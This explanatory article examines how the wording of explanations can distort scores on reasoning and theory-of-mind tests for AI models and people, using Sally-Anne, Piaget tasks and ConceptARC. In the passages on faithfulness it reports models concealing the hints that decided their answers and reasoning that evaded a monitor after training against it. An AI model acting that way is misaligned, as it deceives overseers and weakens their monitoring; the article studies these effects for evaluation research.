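# Whether explanation quality confounds the scoring of AI reasoning and social cognition tests

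## How an explanation can distort a test score

Psychologists and AI researchers test reasoning and social understanding by posing a problem and marking the response. Some tests mark only the answer, while others also ask for and mark an explanation, which is the reason a respondent states for an answer as part of its response. Because an explanation is a piece of writing, it can make a respondent's understanding look better or worse than it is. School examiners have long known this problem, but it is more pressing with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they write fluently on almost any subject, even when their answers are wrong.

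Social cognition tests usually measure theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want, know or intend. In *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) gave children what has become the classic test of this ability. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, another doll, Anne, moves the marble to her own box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks where she will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move it. Researchers call this a false-belief task because a character believes something untrue, and the respondent must say what the character thinks or will do.

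When a test gives marks for explanations, a grader who slightly favors good prose can score a wrong answer above a right one. Suppose two respondents take the Sally-Anne task in writing and must explain their answers. One correctly answers "the basket" and adds: "she dont know, she wasnt there when anne done it." The other answers "the box" and adds: "Sally wants her marble back, and a sensible person searches for an object in the place where it is. Since the marble is now in Anne's box, that is where she will go." Only the first explanation mentions that Sally was absent when Anne moved the marble, which is the fact needed to answer correctly. If the grader gives one mark for the answer and up to three for the explanation, the first respondent might score two (one for the answer and one for the explanation) and the second three (all for the explanation).

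The content of an explanation is the claims and inferences it makes, which can be sound or flawed. Its wording is its fluency, length, structure and tone. An editor could change the clumsy reason to "Sally was out of the room when Anne moved the marble, so she still thinks it is in the basket". This would change the wording a lot but the content only slightly, by spelling out a step that the original left implicit. The grader may be a person or a model judge, which is a language model that grades the responses of other models or of people.

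Many language models also write out step-by-step working before the final answer, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. The explanation is the reason the response gives for its answer. Neither is necessarily an accurate record of how the model reached that answer. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and point out that an explanation can have either without the other. A model whose training text contained the Sally-Anne story thousands of times could produce "the basket" from memory and follow it with a faultless paragraph about Sally's beliefs. That explanation would be unfaithful, even though its content was sound and its wording good.

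### When wording is a confound

A confound is something other than the ability under test that moves the score and differs between the respondents in the comparison. Wording therefore distorts a comparison only if it moves the score, is no part of the ability, and differs between the respondents. A deliberately simple model makes this exact. Let a respondent's score S be its understanding U plus a bonus b × W, where W is the quality of the wording and b is the number of marks the grader gives for each unit of it. For respondents 1 and 2:

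S₁ − S₂ = (U₁ − U₂) + b(W₁ − W₂)

The last term is the distortion. It is zero if wording doesn't affect the score (b = 0) or if the two respondents write equally well. If good wording is part of the ability being tested, the term is not a distortion, because a correct definition of U would include good wording.

Two respondents might each show understanding worth six marks out of ten, while the grader adds half a mark for each point they earn for wording. If one earns four points for wording and the other none, their scores differ by two marks even though they understand equally well. If both earn four points, they tie at eight and the ranking is correct, but both would clear a pass mark of seven that their understanding alone would not reach.

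Specialists in educational testing make the same distinctions in different terms. The *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education, an American professional body, defines a "construct" as the characteristic a test is meant to measure, and "construct-irrelevant variance" as variation in scores that comes from extraneous factors and distorts what the scores mean. In the context of fairness, the glossary uses "bias" for cases where such factors affect different groups of test takers differently.

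In statistics, "confounder" traditionally meant a variable associated with both an exposure (such as a drug) and an outcome. VanderWeele and Shpitser explain in *On the definition of a confounder* (2013) that this definition is inadequate, because adjusting for a variable that meets it can introduce bias instead of removing it. Correcting every test score for explanation length can cause a similar problem. Longer explanations may earn more marks, but if respondents who understand more also have more to say, the correction takes away marks they earned by understanding.

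### Three routes into the score

The most direct distortion occurs when the grader gives credit for wording, which raises the scores of respondents who write well. This happened with the two Sally-Anne respondents. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick used the term "construct-irrelevant easiness" for a broader family of such effects, in which extraneous clues or familiar material lead some people to score too high for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) notes that model judges tend to favour longer explanations. Detailed technical language can also make a wrong verdict look credible, a risk that *SpeechCritic* (2026) describes in models that assess recorded speech.

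Whether a test is open to this distortion depends on how it is scored. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard test sets) for language models from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 40.7% relied exclusively on exact matching, which compares the response with a stored answer, so style can't affect the score. Model judges did at least some of the scoring in 17.1%, and human raters in 13.0%. So credit for wording was a problem for a minority of benchmarks, at least up to 2024, though these include the kinds of tests where people most want to see reasons.

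Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, even if nobody marks the explanation. To say why Sally will look in a particular place, a respondent has to set down what Sally saw, which may lead them to the right answer when a quick reply would have been wrong. This usually raises scores. In their review, *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) cite several methods that raise models' theory-of-mind scores by prompting them to take a character's perspective or to reason in a set structure. Outside social reasoning, *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared small Qwen 3 models with and without a reasoning trace on a multilingual test of judging. The models that reasoned first averaged 84.45, and the others averaged 75.57. The gain is not guaranteed, as Hu and colleagues also cite work in which models did badly at following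 conversations between people who knew different things, even with step-by-step prompting.

An explanation written after the answer cannot change that answer, although the instruction to explain may still affect how the respondent approaches the question. A model that writes a reasoning trace by default may gain less from being asked to explain than older models did, which is a reason to measure the effect separately for each model. The effect confounds a comparison only if it differs between the groups, as when an experimenter asks a model to explain its answers but asks people only to tick a box.

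Weak expression can make a score too low. A respondent may understand why Sally will go to the basket but fail to put the reason into words. Messick calls this kind of problem "construct-irrelevant difficulty". His example is a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading, so that poor readers and people with limited English seem to know less than they do. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), the joint manual of three American professional bodies, notes that even in a reading comprehension test, the skill needed to write a response may not be part of what the test is meant to measure.

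In the 1985 experiment, children passed by indicating the right place. Of the children with Down syndrome, 12 of 14 passed, compared with 23 of the 27 children without a diagnosis and 4 of the 20 autistic children. Down syndrome often delays speech, so if the experimenters had also marked the children's spoken reasons, the children with Down syndrome might have looked much less capable of following Sally's beliefs. Developmental psychologists have repeatedly encountered this problem. According to Hu and colleagues, young children who fail demanding theory of mind tests have shown some theory of mind on similar tasks with lighter incidental demands. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks required a specific output format, which can itself be a challenge for models.

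Weak expression and grading problems are easy to confuse because both lower a clumsy writer's marks, but they need different remedies. A grader who learns to ignore style will give the clumsy Sally-Anne respondent full credit, since the answer contains the key fact, but can't help a respondent who leaves the fact out. When a fluent model sits the same written test as people who write with difficulty, credit for wording raises the model's score and weak expression lowers theirs, which widens the gap between them.

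### Naming the ability first

Whether an explanation's wording is extraneous depends on what the test is for, so it can't be judged from the explanation alone. In Messick's example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas may well be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it counts in a test of "mathematical power", a broader goal that American mathematics teachers had defined to include both knowledge and communication. Test designers often leave open what their tests measure. In Bean and colleagues' review, 78.2% of benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned something whose meaning is contested.

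Theory of mind is one such contested case. Leslie (1994), one of the psychologists behind the Sally-Anne experiment, traces the term to Premack and Woodruff, who coined it in 1978 for the ability to "predict, explain and interpret" behaviour in terms of mental states. By that definition, a test designer can fairly claim that explaining is part of the ability. But this justifies scoring only what an explanation says, not how well it is written. "She dont know, she wasnt there" explains Sally's behaviour by her state of mind despite its errors, while the polished paragraph about sensible people gets the explanation wrong.

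Test designers also choose whether to measure the decision to think about other minds at all. In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) divide theory of mind into two steps. The first is recognising that a situation calls for it, and how deeply, and the second is drawing the correct inference. They argue that existing benchmarks make the first step obvious. When they asked models how many layers of belief a question involved, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, was almost always right. Asking a system to "explain what Sally believes" also gives away the first step. This spoils a test of whether the system considers other people's beliefs unprompted, but may do no harm if the designer cares only about the inference.

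Hu and colleagues raise the most basic question, which is what people mean when they say that a model "has" theory of mind. They may mean that it attributes the same mental states as people do when given the same evidence, or that it does so by the same computation. In the review's notation, people map an observed action A to a mental state M by a function f, and a model maps A to M′ by a function f′. Humanlike behaviour requires M = M′, while humanlike computation requires f = f′. A lookup table of products gives the same answers as a person multiplying any pair of numbers in the table, but it doesn't multiply anything. Similarly, an engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its sensors register a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test, which psychologists use to find out whether an animal or a child recognises its own reflection, but nobody would conclude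 that the robot had recognised itself.

Hu and colleagues trace much of the dispute over language models to this ambiguity. Studies that report success mostly count humanlike answers, while studies that report failure mostly probe the method behind the answers, so both can be correct. The review favours judging a system by its computation, because nobody will ever write a test for every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible. That seems right for anyone who wants to predict what a system will do in a new situation. But the approach has difficulties, some of which the review concedes. Every test observes behaviour, so testers must infer the computation, and it is unclear what would make activity spread across a neural network "the same" as a psychologist's description of human thought.

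The value of an explanation depends on whether the tester is measuring humanlike behaviour or the underlying computation. If the target is behaviour, an explanation is one more output to compare with what people produce, and a polished paragraph may be less humanlike than a blunt sentence. If the target is computation, an explanation is useful evidence about f′ only to the extent that it is faithful. Hu and colleagues imagine a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model might correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen merely because forks are usually in kitchens. If asked why, it could still give the textbook reason that Anne believes the fork is there.

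A model's stated reasons for an answer sometimes differ from its actual ones. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises experiments in which models frequently based their answers on a hint in the question without mentioning it in their reasoning traces. Testers also cannot look up how faithful a given model is, because researchers cannot observe the decision process directly and rely on indirect measures, whose results vary across tasks and models (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026). In November 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reported a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests for reasoning traces. A test of computation should therefore give no credit for good wording and less credit for sound content than it seems to deserve.

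Wording is not a confound when the test is meant to measure clear communication. A hospital choosing a system to explain a patient's behaviour to worried relatives needs one that understands the patient and can explain the behaviour in words the family will follow. A grader who ignored wording would be measuring the wrong thing. Messick accepts that a test used to predict job performance may reward a skill the job requires. The hospital would still benefit from following Bean and colleagues' advice to measure the components of a compound ability separately, because a system that understands the patient but explains badly could get the same total as one that explains well but misunderstands the patient.

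## Deciding whether an explanation should count

After naming the ability to be measured, a test designer must decide whether respondents can pass with the right answer alone or must also give an acceptable reason for it. Developmental psychologists argued over this choice for decades because it affects the age at which children seem to acquire a concept.

### The dispute over children's reasons

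Much of the argument concerned tasks devised by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. *Cognitive Development* (Gelman, 1978) describes one of them, the number conservation task. An experimenter lays out two rows of checkers, matched one to one, and the child agrees that they have the same number. The experimenter then spreads out one row and asks again. Five-year-olds tend to say that the longer row has more, while eight-year-olds say that the number is the same. Piaget credited a child with the concept only if the child also backed the correct judgement with a logical argument, such as that nobody had added or removed anything.

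This criterion guards against false passes. The question has only two or three possible replies, so a child can be right by luck, or by repeating the reply that was right a minute earlier. But the criterion also causes false failures, when a child understands that the number is unchanged and can't explain why.

The psychologist Charles Brainerd argued in 1973 that children should be scored on their judgements alone, and he and Valerie Reyna still defended this position in 1990. Their opponents Chapman and Lindenberger (1992) summarise the argument in *Transitivity Judgments, Memory for Premises, and Models of Children's Reasoning*. On this view, children can fully understand a logical relation without being able to put it into words, so asking for reasons adds a burden unrelated to the logic. Reyna and Brainerd also held that spoken reasons have no particular advantage over patterns of right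 and wrong judgements as evidence of how a child thinks.

Requiring explanations may also have led studies to conflicting results. Brainerd and Hooper (1975), in *A methodological analysis of developmental studies of identity conservation and equivalence conservation*, reviewed studies that disagreed about which of two ideas children grasp first, that a quantity stays the same when its shape changes or that two equal quantities stay equal when one of them changes shape. They attributed the disagreement to two probable errors, which were requiring explanations as well as judgements and testing older children. If children become able to explain both ideas at about the same age, a test that requires explanations will not show that they understood one of them earlier.

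Defenders of explanations pointed to right answers that children reached without the reasoning under test. Their main example was transitivity, the inference that if stick A is longer than stick B, and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C. Children typically solve Piaget's version of this problem at seven or eight. Bryant and Trabasso reported in 1971 that four-year-olds could solve such problems after training that fixed the comparisons in their memory, but critics replied that this version of the task didn't require transitive reasoning. Chapman and Lindenberger demonstrated the problem in a 1988 experiment. In one condition, the objects lay in order of size, so children could answer from position alone. In the other condition, position was no help. With the ordered objects, children explained, for example, that A was longer because it was on the right. In the other condition, they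 combined the comparisons. An experimenter who recorded only the judgements would have credited both groups with the same reasoning.

Reyna and Brainerd disagreed. They compared the ordered objects to a scratch pad, since nobody concludes that a person who adds on paper can't add. Chapman and Lindenberger answered that the setup was more like giving someone piles of objects to count, so that they could reach the sum without adding. Their analogy seems better, because a child who judges length from position never has to combine two comparisons. However, they treated drawing an inference and justifying it to another person as two competencies, which researchers should measure independently before asking how they are related. They did not claim that spoken reasons are good measures of logical competence.

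That position lets a researcher use explanations as evidence without making them a condition of passing. Gelman describes a study in which children's explanations helped distinguish understanding from mimicry when their answers could not. Botvin and Murray took first-graders who had failed conservation tasks and had them either discuss the tasks with children who had passed or just listen to the children disagree. Both groups improved dramatically. The newly successful children mostly said that nothing had been added or taken away, or that the change didn't matter, while the original passers were more inclined to say that the change could be reversed or that one dimension made up for another. Because the two groups favoured different reasons, Gelman concludes that the newly successful children were not simply repeating what they had heard.

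### What the requirement does to a comparison

Requiring an explanation can make two groups that understand equally well score differently. Suppose 100 children and 100 AI systems take the same test, and 60 in each group understand it. The other 40 in each group guess, and half of them guess right. If the examiner marks only the answers, 80 in each group pass.

Now the examiner also requires an acceptable explanation. Among those who understand, 70% of the children and all of the systems supply one, because the systems write fluently. Among the 20 lucky guessers in each group, 10% of the children and 60% of the systems write something the grader accepts. The passes fall to 42 + 2 = 44 children and 60 + 12 = 72 systems.

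| Invented example | Children | Fluent systems |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the test | 60 | 60 |
| Pass on the answer alone | 80 | 80 |
| Pass on answer and explanation | 44 | 72 |
| Pass on both without understanding | 2 | 12 |
| Understand but fail | 18 | 0 |

In this example, requiring explanations misjudges no more individuals than marking answers alone. Answer-only scoring misjudges 20 respondents in each group, all of them lucky guessers. Requiring explanations misjudges 20 children (2 who should have failed and 18 who should have passed) and 12 systems. It also makes a child's pass better evidence of understanding: 42 of the 44 children who pass understand the test (95%), compared with 60 of 80 (75%) under answer-only scoring. An examiner who licenses individuals, and who fears a false pass more than a false failure, could reasonably prefer to require explanations. However, the requirement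 is unsuitable for research comparing children with systems, because it creates a 28-point gap between groups that understand equally well.

The general formula is short. If U respondents understand and L others guess right, the number who pass on both is

passes = sU + fL

where s is the share of those who understand, and f the share of lucky guessers, whose explanation the grader accepts. The comparison is safe if s and f are the same in both groups, and otherwise only if the differences happen to cancel out. With a fluent model on one side and young children or hurried volunteers on the other, there is little reason to expect either. Some theory-of-mind tests add marks for the explanation to marks for the answer instead of requiring both, but the same two shares still affect their totals.

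Answer-only scoring makes its own assumption that respondents who don't understand guess equally well in both groups. Suppose the 40 systems without understanding have found a pattern in the questions that gives the right answer nine times out of ten. Then 96 systems pass but still only 80 children, and no one can tell why from the answers alone. This is the strongest reason to look at explanations, since a respondent who relies on such a pattern may describe it.

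### What the rules revealed in ConceptARC

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, looked for patterns of this kind in visual puzzles. Their revised version of October 2026 covers all 480 tasks in ConceptARC, a benchmark built around 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside. Each task shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The researchers tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all from 2025. Each model had to return the finished grid and state the rule in words. The researchers compared the models with online volunteers who had solved the same tasks in an earlier study.

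The researchers marked the grid and the rule separately. They marked a grid correct only if it matched the stored solution exactly. They called a rule "correct-intended" if it captured the concept the task's designers had in mind, "correct-unintended" if it fitted the examples but missed that concept, and "incorrect" if it didn't fit the examples.

In one task, the solver sees a strip of colours and must return the middle one. The models received the colours as numbers. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent numbers, sort them and return the second smallest. This fitted the examples and produced the right grid, but it relied on numerical order, and the numbers were assigned to colours arbitrarily, so the researchers classed it as correct-unintended. o3's rule was to return the middle element of a one-dimensional list, with a formula for its index. The researchers classed this as correct-intended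 even though it was worded like a programming instruction, so in this case they judged the rule by its content, not its wording.

To check the classification, four annotators independently labelled 192 rules. Pairs of annotators agreed on 84.8% of the rules on average, and the mean Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.70 (zero is chance and one is perfect). This level of agreement is good enough to support a difference of 20 points between groups, but not one of two or three.

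When the tasks came as text and the models could run Python code, o3 produced the correct grid for 75.6% of tasks, slightly more than the volunteers' 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, as did about 27% of Gemini's and about 19% of Claude's, compared with about 7% of the volunteers'. On answers alone, o3 looked at least as good as people at the abstract reasoning that the benchmark's designers wanted to test.

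The human figure of 7% is uncertain because the researchers could not classify the rules behind 18.8% of the volunteers' correct grids. Some volunteers wrote too unclearly, and others gave no usable rule. None of o3's correct grids in the text condition had this problem. Excluding the unclassifiable cases raises the human figure to about 9%. If all of them reflected an unintended or incorrect rule, the figure would be 26%, almost level with o3's. This is unlikely, given how few of the readable rules were poor, but the data don't rule it out.

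If Beger and colleagues had required both a correct grid and a stated rule recognisable as the intended one, o3 would have scored 55% and the volunteers 54%. If the volunteers' unclassifiable rules were as good as their readable ones, their score would be about 67%. So people either roughly tie with o3 or beat it by more than 11 points, depending on how unclear rules are scored. By keeping a separate category for these rules, the researchers avoided counting poor writing as poor reasoning.

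The gap reversed when the tasks were presented as images. The model o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of tasks but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. The figures were 14.4% and 6.9% for Claude, and 23.5% and 5.8% for Gemini. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place, so they could return a wrong grid even when they had identified the right rule. Scoring only the grids therefore understated what the models had grasped.

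These results are limited because the volunteers saw images while the models in the main comparison read numbers, which makes numerical shortcuts easier. Nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts with the text version. Beger and colleagues accept this but argue that the text version is the right place to test earlier claims of humanlike reasoning in AI, because those claims were based on it. Their image condition provides a partial check, and 30% of o3's correct grids there still came with an unintended or incorrect rule. However, a model that misreads an image can also state a rule that only looks like a shortcut.

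The earlier study collected volunteers' rules only for correct grids, so we can't tell how often people also found the right rule but then produced a wrong grid. When the researchers ran 48 test items three times, a model's rule fell into the same class every time for only 54% to 56% of items, although the overall percentages were stable. The 27% therefore describes o3's general tendency, and the label on one item is weak evidence of how o3 would solve that item next time. Stronger models have since replaced all three, and the researchers did not classify the rules of any newer model.

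### How often a right answer hides a bad reason

Other researchers have counted flawed reasoning behind right answers and reached very different totals. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) examined step-by-step solutions that ten models wrote to questions about supplied passages. Annotators marked whether the passage supported each step, either directly or by valid deduction. Of the solutions with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still ended in the correct answer.

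The percentage is the share of flawed solutions that reached a correct answer, so it doesn't show that half of all correct answers rest on bad reasoning. Pham and colleagues also chose the 437 solutions in their test set because model judges had disagreed about them, so the set contains more doubtful cases than ordinary output would.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, studied more recent models on harder questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 79 physics questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam in numbered steps, producing 237 solutions in all. Physicists and AI models reviewed each solution for its first false step, and the lead author resolved disagreements. In the end, 107 solutions were judged to contain an error, and 24 of those still reached the correct answer.

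The researchers then examined what role the error played in each of the 24 cases. In eight, the model made the error in a line of reasoning it later abandoned, or corrected it before the end. In seven, the error was in a side remark, and in another seven it was a calculation slip that didn't affect the answer. Only two were substantive failures, in which the model had no valid argument for its correct answer. One of these questions asked, in part, whether a certain resonance frequency of a violin rises or falls when the player fits a mute. The model correctly answered that it falls, but based its argument on the amplitude of the vibration, which is a different quantity.

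| Study and flaw counted | Flawed responses that end correctly | Correct answers with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Beger and colleagues: rule other than the intended one (o3, text) | 49% (99 of 202) | 27% (99 of 363) |
| Pham and colleagues: a step the passage doesn't support | 49.5% | not reported |
| Yeadon and colleagues: any false step | 22% (24 of 107) | 16% (24 of 154) |
| Yeadon and colleagues: no valid argument for the answer | not reported | 1% (2 of 154) |

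Different definitions of an error account for much of the spread. Imagine three responses to the Sally-Anne story that all give the right answer, "the basket". The first explains that Sally was out in the garden and didn't see Anne move the marble. Pham and colleagues would count the garden as an unsupported step, because the story doesn't mention one. Yeadon and colleagues probably wouldn't count it as an error, because their rules excuse plausible but unsupported claims. The second response gives the right reason but adds that marbles are made of wood. Yeadon and colleagues would count that false remark as an error, but not as a substantive failure. The third reasons that people always look in baskets first. Only the third gives no good reason to expect Sally to look in the basket, so only its explanation casts doubt on the respondent's understanding of Sally's belief.

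Beger and colleagues' definition also differs, because a correct-unintended rule may contain no false statement. They say they don't regard such rules as errors, only as mismatches with the concept being tested.

The studies also differ in their models and questions. Some of Pham and colleagues' questions come from standardised multiple-choice exams, where a poor argument can easily lead to the right option. Yeadon and colleagues left out multiple-choice questions to make lucky guesses less likely. But the definition of a flawed solution changes the count even within the physics study, where the same 154 correct answers include 24 flawed solutions if any false step counts, and two if a false step counts only when it leaves the answer without a valid argument.

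A tester who wants to know whether right answers reflect understanding should count only failures in the argument for the answer. Counting every flawed step would greatly exaggerate the problem, though it is useful for other purposes, such as deciding whether a reader can rely on each sentence of a model's summary of a contract. Even the smaller count should be treated with some caution. The lead author had to settle the error labels in 16 of the 24 cases, and the reviewers may have missed subtle flaws because they knew the correct answers.

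Knowing the right answer had a much larger effect on model judges. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight language models to look for errors in the solutions, with and without the answer key. Having the key raised the share of solutions flagged by 30 percentage points when the final answer was wrong. When the final answer was correct but the solution contained a hidden error, the key did not clearly change the share flagged (−8 points, 95% interval −20 to +3). The judges seem to have checked the final answer more than the reasoning.

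The researchers confirmed this by changing the key and leaving the solutions alone. When the key listed a flawed solution's wrong answer as correct, seven judges flagged such solutions 66 points less often than with the true key. When sound solutions were paired with a false key, flagging rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases the judge located the supposed error inside the reasoning. If a model judge sees the key while marking explanations, the explanation score therefore partly counts the final answer a second time.

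Hiding the answer key avoids the double counting but makes the judge's job harder. Without the key, the eight judges' balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on flawed and sound solutions) was 0.637, where 0.5 is chance. The best judge, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 0.844. On material this difficult, a designer who wants explanations marked well should first test the judge on solutions with known errors, including some that end in the right answer.

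### Whether the stated reason is the real one

All of this evidence is open to the objection that an explanation may be unfaithful. If o3 solved a puzzle in one way and described another, its stated rule isn't evidence of how it reasoned. The hint experiments mentioned earlier show that models sometimes leave out what decided their answer. The objection also applies to people. Chapman and Lindenberger cite Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 finding that people don't necessarily have accurate insight into their own thinking, and add that children presumably have less accurate insight than adults.

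How much an explanation reveals about a model's reasoning seems to depend on the task and on how the model was trained. Yeadon and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a reader can learn less from a reasoning trace when a planted cue mainly affects the final response than when an added condition shapes the intermediate steps. A model can skip the reasoning if it has memorised the answer or found it in a hint, but it has less opportunity to do so on a new puzzle that takes several steps to solve. Yeadon and colleagues also cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning produced reasoning that evaded the monitor. Training a model to score well on explanations may likewise make them less informative about its reasoning, even as its marks rise.

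Beger and colleagues checked whether the stated rules matched their accompanying grids, including the wrong grids. The rules matched in more than 90% of cases for every model, and in 98.1% for o3 in the text condition. This excludes explanations unrelated to the answer, but it does not show that the explanations are faithful. Many rules can produce the same grid, so a model could find the grid by a numerical shortcut, then state the intended rule, and the two would still match.

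A model that invents an explanation to please its reader is unlikely to invent a strange one, so strange explanations are more believable than conventional ones. When Gemini wrote that it had sorted shapes by size and then by colour number, it was probably describing something close to what it had done. A textbook rule is weaker evidence, because the model could have given it whatever method it used. If unfaithful explanations mostly give textbook rules in place of shortcuts, o3's true rate of shortcuts is higher than 27%.

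The published percentages can also be used to check whether o3's stated rules predict its accuracy. When o3 stated the intended rule for a text task, its grid was correct in 264 of 275 cases (96%). When it stated an unintended rule that fitted the examples, its grid was correct in 76 of 137 cases (55%). This difference is what one would expect if o3 was mostly using the rules it stated, but it isn't proof, because harder tasks might lead to both unintended rules and wrong grids.

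Chapman and Lindenberger used a similar test for the reasons given by the children in their study. If the children really used position when the objects lay in order, the task should have been easier in that condition, and having more comparisons to remember should not have made it harder. Both predictions held, and extra comparisons affected performance when position was no help. The reasons were credible because they matched the pattern of the children's answers.

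For models, an equivalent test is to remove the feature that the explanation mentions. Beger and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment with GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model. They used the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the older and harder benchmark on which ConceptARC is based, and replaced each colour number with an arbitrary symbol such as a question mark, which left the logic of every puzzle unchanged. Accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. GPT-5.2 evidently depended on the numbers to some extent, as the odd rules of the earlier models had suggested. This evidence doesn't rely on any model's account of its own reasoning.

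## Reading theory-of-mind scores that add answers and explanations

The ConceptARC researchers marked each grid and each rule separately, so readers can see how the two relate. Some theory-of-mind studies instead publish a single score that adds the marks for the answer and the explanation. Readers can't tell from that score alone whether a respondent misunderstood the story or explained it badly, but they can often narrow the possibilities if they know the marking rule.

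### One mark for the answer, two for the reason

In spring 2023, van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues compared 11 language models with 73 children aged 7 to 10 at two schools in the Netherlands (*Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, 2023). Four were base models, which have learned only to continue a text. The other seven were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had trained them further to follow instructions and answer questions. All 11 models are now obsolete, but the study is still useful because the researchers describe their marking in detail.

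The 37 younger children, aged 7 and 8, took two Sally-Anne tests and the Strange Stories test. The first Sally-Anne test was the familiar version, except that Sally leaves a ball in her box, so the right answer is "the box". The second tested reasoning about a belief about another belief. An ice-cream seller moves his truck from the fountain to the swings, and tells Sally and Anne separately. Sally doesn't know that Anne has heard, so the right answer to where Sally thinks Anne went to buy ice cream is "to the fountain".

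The psychologist Francesca Happé published the Strange Stories in 1994. In each story, a character says something that isn't literally true, and the respondent must work out why. Van Duijn and colleagues used seven, ranging from a simple lie to a double bluff. In one, a girl who hoped for a rabbit at Christmas unwraps a pile of books and says she is really happy with them. The respondent must say whether this is true (it isn't) and why she says it (to spare her parents' feelings).

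On all of these items, a right answer earned one mark. Two expert raters then agreed on a mark for the reason, which the researchers call the motivation. A missing, irrelevant or wrong reason earned nothing, a partly appropriate one earned one mark, and a complete one earned two. If a is the mark for the answer and m the mark for the reason, the item's score is

score = (a + m) / 3

The explanation is worth two thirds of the marks. A child who correctly says "the box" but gives no usable reason scores (1 + 0) / 3 = 0.33, the same as a child who wrongly says "the basket" but gives a partly appropriate reason, (0 + 1) / 3. Scores of 0 and 1 each have a single meaning, but 0.67 can mean either a right answer with a partial reason or a wrong answer with a complete one.

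### What the children's averages leave open

The children averaged 0.45 on the first Sally-Anne test and 0.225 on the second. Van Duijn and colleagues considered these scores low for the children's age and suggested two reasons, both of which involve weak expression lowering a score. The children had to read the stories on a screen and type their replies, which takes language skill, conscientiousness and some practice with computers. They also had to explain their answers, which the original test did not require.

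Under the marking rule, between 45% and 100% of the children could have answered correctly on the first test. Let p be the share of right answers and r the average mark for reasons, out of 2. Then p + r = 3 × 0.45 = 1.35. Every child may have answered correctly, with reasons averaging only 0.35, or just 45% may have done so, all with perfect reasons, while the rest earned nothing. If every child did answer correctly, a model that answered correctly only half the time, but always gave a complete reason when it was right, would average 0.50 and rank above children who had made no mistakes about where Sally would look.

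On the second test, p + r = 0.675, so at most 67.5% of the children's answers were right. The marks for reasons therefore can't account for all of the low score, although typing may also have spoiled some answers. The researchers have put all their scores and ratings online, so anyone can recover the answers alone.

The base models had help that the children did not. Before asking an instruction-tuned model "Why?", Van Duijn and colleagues put its own answer back into the prompt. The base models strayed from the question so often that the researchers inserted the correct answer instead. A base model that had wrongly answered "the basket" could therefore be given the correct answer, "the box", explain it fully and score 0.67, well above the children's average. Three of the four base models beat the children on the first-order Sally-Anne test. The researchers acknowledge the advantage but conclude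 that it made no difference, because no base model matched the children overall. That is reasonable for the overall ranking, but the inserted answers could still have contributed to the first-order result.

Other evidence suggests that the raters were not just rewarding good prose. The models were told not to use many words, which limited their chance to impress by length. On a completely rewritten version of the second-order story, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored substantially below the children, who averaged only 0.225. If fluent writing had reliably earned even one of the three marks, both models would have scored at least 0.33.

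The researchers also checked whether the models did better on open questions than on closed ones (those with a fixed set of answers). They found no difference, as the models that struggled with one kind also struggled with the other. This suggests that scoring explanations did not change the models' ranking much. It is weaker evidence about how the models compare with children, because writing ability differs far more between the models and children than among the models. If explanations raised every model's score by a similar amount, the ranking would stay the same, but every model would score higher relative to the children.

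### Strange Stories and Imposing Memory

The 36 older children, aged 9 and 10, took the Imposing Memory test, which does not require explanations. It has long stories followed by true-or-false questions. Ten of the questions concern beliefs about other beliefs, such as whether Helen thought Sam did not believe that she knew where to buy stamps. The other 12 only require the respondent to remember what happened.

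On the Strange Stories, where raters marked the reasons, most instruction-tuned models scored close to the children or above them, and GPT-4 was nearly perfect. On Imposing Memory, almost all of them scored below the children, with GPT-4 the main exception. GPT-3.5 scored well above the children on most of the Strange Stories but did worst of the instruction-tuned models on Imposing Memory.

This is the pattern to expect if marks for explanations had favoured the models. But the study was not designed to test that, and too many other things changed at the same time:

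- The children were different and older. They heard the stories read aloud, saw drawings, could go back through the text and answered by pressing a button.
- The Strange Stories depend on understanding jokes, lies and sarcasm, which are common in the text that models learn from. Imposing Memory requires the respondent to keep track of a long plot. Most models also fell below the children on the memory questions, which involve no theory of mind.
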